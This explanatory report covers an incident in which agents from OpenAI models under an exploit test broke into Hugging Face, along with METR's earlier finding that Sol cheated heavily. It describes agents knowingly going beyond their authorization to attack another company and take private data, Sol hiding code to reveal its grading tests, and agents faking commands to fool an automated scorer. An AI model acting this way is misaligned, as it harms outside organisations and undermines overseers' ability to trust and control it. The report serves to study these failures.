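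Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and the company had locked the agents out by 13 July. When it published its disclosure on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI noticed only on 19 July, after agents had moved on to its own research servers and set off an alert. It connected the two events on 20 July and disclosed them publicly on 21 July.

### What the agents were after

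Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI (2026) said the same in its first statement. A later outside investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

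Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the flaw does not allow the attack the test demands. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents soon worked out how to calculate the secret text that proves success. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check for whether the solver used the intended flaw. They expected to fail this check, so they looked for ways to fool it and thought Hugging Face might hold clues.

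Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scoring system seemed to be the main motive for about 60 of them.

The attack was pointless even for the agents' own purposes, because OpenAI's version of the test had no second check. If OpenAI also left out that check when it graded Sol for the published ExploitGym scores, those scores may include successes that the benchmark's rules would exclude. Comparing them with the academic results for Mythos Preview would then overstate Sol's ability.

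The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote in its reasoning: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators found an agent that refused to take part and another that limited what it did, but more than 90% of the agents active in the message exchange when the attack began soon joined in.

These findings rely on Sol's analysis of the records, which were too long for three people to read. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also chose the period they could examine and could redact what they published, although they said they had noted in the text any removal that mattered to their conclusions.

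### Which model did what

OpenAI's first statement described "a combination" of models, Sol and a more capable one. The later accounts separate them more clearly.

| | Unreleased research model | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the attacking agents | about 95% | about 5% |
| Getting into Hugging Face | worked out the main series of attacks | repeated one of those attacks on a different server process |
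| Getting further | reached several groups of servers, private code and staff messaging | obtained temporary credentials for one server, but the system refused its attempts to go further |
| Data taken | private datasets and archives | a few rows of one private dataset, which it copied to a public one, and ten protected rows of another |

Sol mostly relied on discoveries made by the unreleased model. One of Sol's agents read the ten protected rows with a credential it had found in the shared messages.

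OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol, with training intended to make it more persistent and better at working with other agents. The difference in what the two models did may therefore be due more to training than to scale.

Sol's 5% share of the attacking agents does not show how likely a Sol agent was to join the attack, because OpenAI did not publish how many agents of each kind it started. The investigators did identify 122 Sol agents and 1,074 of the other kind that found the messages, which allows a rough comparison. About 700 agents joined the attack. If 5% of them were Sol agents, about 35 of the 122 (29%) took part, compared with about 665 of the 1,074 others (62%). Some agents may have finished their runs before the attack started, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

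### What the break-in adds to the planned tests

In UK AISI's simulated networks, Sol started with network access, was told to attack and faced no defenders. The July agents started in a sealed environment without instructions to attack, and the company they attacked had monitoring and real data to protect. They also lacked the source code that most exploit tests supply.

OpenAI cited the institute's results for Sol and wrote that the incident implied "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". That conclusion is fair for OpenAI's models as a group but too strong for Sol alone, because Sol repeated an attack that others had worked out and got little further.

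The number of agents also sets the incident apart from the earlier tests. OpenAI had started tens of thousands, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Suppose an attack has three obstacles, and each agent has a 1% chance of getting past each one. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of passing all three, and the chance that any of 700 agents working separately would succeed is only 0.07%. If the agents share every discovery, they all get past an obstacle once one of them does. The chance that at least one of 700 gets past a given obstacle is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or 99.9%, so the group would pass all three about 99.7% of the time.

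The real agents were less efficient, because they duplicated work and got in each other's way. But the example shows how models that usually fail at hard tasks could succeed together, and why Sol's success rate in separate attempts may understate what a large group of Sol agents could do. None of the published tests of Sol measured hundreds of copies sharing their discoveries.

Other features of the incident limit what we can learn from it about ordinary attackers. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests, and Wijk and colleagues thought it likely that these would have stopped many of the agents' actions. Some agents also had enough computing budget to run for days, though OpenAI kept the exact amounts secret. The agents were not stealthy either, and Hugging Face caught them, which fits Irregular's finding that Sol was not good at staying hidden. But the attack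 spread over the weekend, and Hugging Face did not end it until Monday. It later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

### The warnings of 26 June

OpenAI had warned about this kind of behaviour before the break-in. It reported in its preview card that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. In a passage quoted by R&D World, it also admitted "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

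On the same day, METR (2026) published an outside test that had largely failed because Sol cheated so much. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

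Sol's result depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures reliable. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness, although it noted that the wording of tasks can affect the rate.

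In one case, Sol hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face two weeks later sought the same kind of information. METR's test was a good predictor of their motive, but it gave no sign that agents would break into another company to get the information.

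The warning was also about Sol, but a different model did most of the damage. OpenAI later found that a training run that contributed to the research model had rewarded attempts to search for hidden files and grading code, and that these attempts had become more common during the run. The tendency probably came from how OpenAI was training its models at the time rather than from something specific to Sol.

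METR was somewhat reassured because Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see and OpenAI had detected and reported incidents itself. This suggested to METR that the company would also notice something worse. That confidence now looks too generous. METR published its report on the day agents took control of the package store, and OpenAI let the run continue after an alert. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report, but METR said their review had not changed its conclusions.

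METR had also warned that later models might learn to hide bad behaviour from monitors, and that a test before release could not rule this out. That warning has held up better. In July, at least 7% of the agents whose records the investigators read had faked some of the commands in them. The examples the investigators found were small trials meant to fool the automated scorer, not people.

### A different risk from misuse

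The reported reason for delaying Sol was that outsiders might use it to attack someone. No outsider was involved in the July break-in, and the people running the test did not want an attack. The preview restricted which customers could use Sol but left OpenAI free to run it internally, so neither the preview nor a longer delay would have prevented the break-in.

OpenAI's own policy does cover this risk, requiring safeguards against a High-rated model's own misbehaviour before the company uses it internally on a large scale. A test with tens of thousands of agents is large by any ordinary standard, and the safeguards around it failed. OpenAI might still argue that a test is not the kind of use the rule is meant to cover.

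The distinction between the two risks matters less to the victim. Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the main US anti-hacking law, and compared the attack to the Morris worm, an experiment that spread across the early internet. He suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

A criminal could also organise agents this way on purpose, as OpenAI warns in its technical report. Someone using the public version of Sol would have to get past the safeguards that were off in July, and hundreds of agents attacking one company would be hard to hide from account reviews. But OpenAI expects other developers' models to reach comparable ability soon, including some that anyone can download and run without such checks.

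### Why defenders wanted fewer refusals

The break-in showed how safeguards can hinder defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, whose providers it did not name. This required submitting thousands of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that CAISI had assessed in July, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face finished the analysis in hours and said such work would usually take days.

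Investigators at OpenAI's offices had the same problem. Wijk and colleagues needed Sol to read records of attacks, but found that the cyber filters interfered until OpenAI gave them access without the filters. They called this access crucial for their work.

By the time OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, it had added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Members still met refusals until August, when OpenAI offered GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders. The model completed 95% of advanced cyber requests, which could save an incident team dealing with stolen credentials from spending hours rephrasing refused requests or switching to a weaker model.

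Someone who stole such an account would also get few refusals, so preventing misuse depends much more on OpenAI noticing when a user behaves like an attacker.

### The flaws in Chrome's engine

OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in the V8 engine that together allow an escape from its inner sandbox. Sol had made the same kind of escape in ExploitBench, but only when given a description of each flaw and its fix.

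The result goes further than anything OpenAI reported in June from VulnLMP, where Sol built exploit primitives but no full-chain exploit on its own. The two V8 flaws do not make a full chain either, because exploiting them does not get an attacker out of Chrome's outer sandbox.

GPT-5.6-Cyber also had extra training and worked with expert researchers, while the June result concerned what Sol could do alone. The researchers could supply the judgement that Sol had lacked in VulnLMP. The V8 discovery is therefore compatible with the June result, but it suggests that the result was a poor guide to what a skilled team could do with a model built on Sol. OpenAI has not published enough about the search to show how much of the judgement came from the researchers and how much from the extra training.
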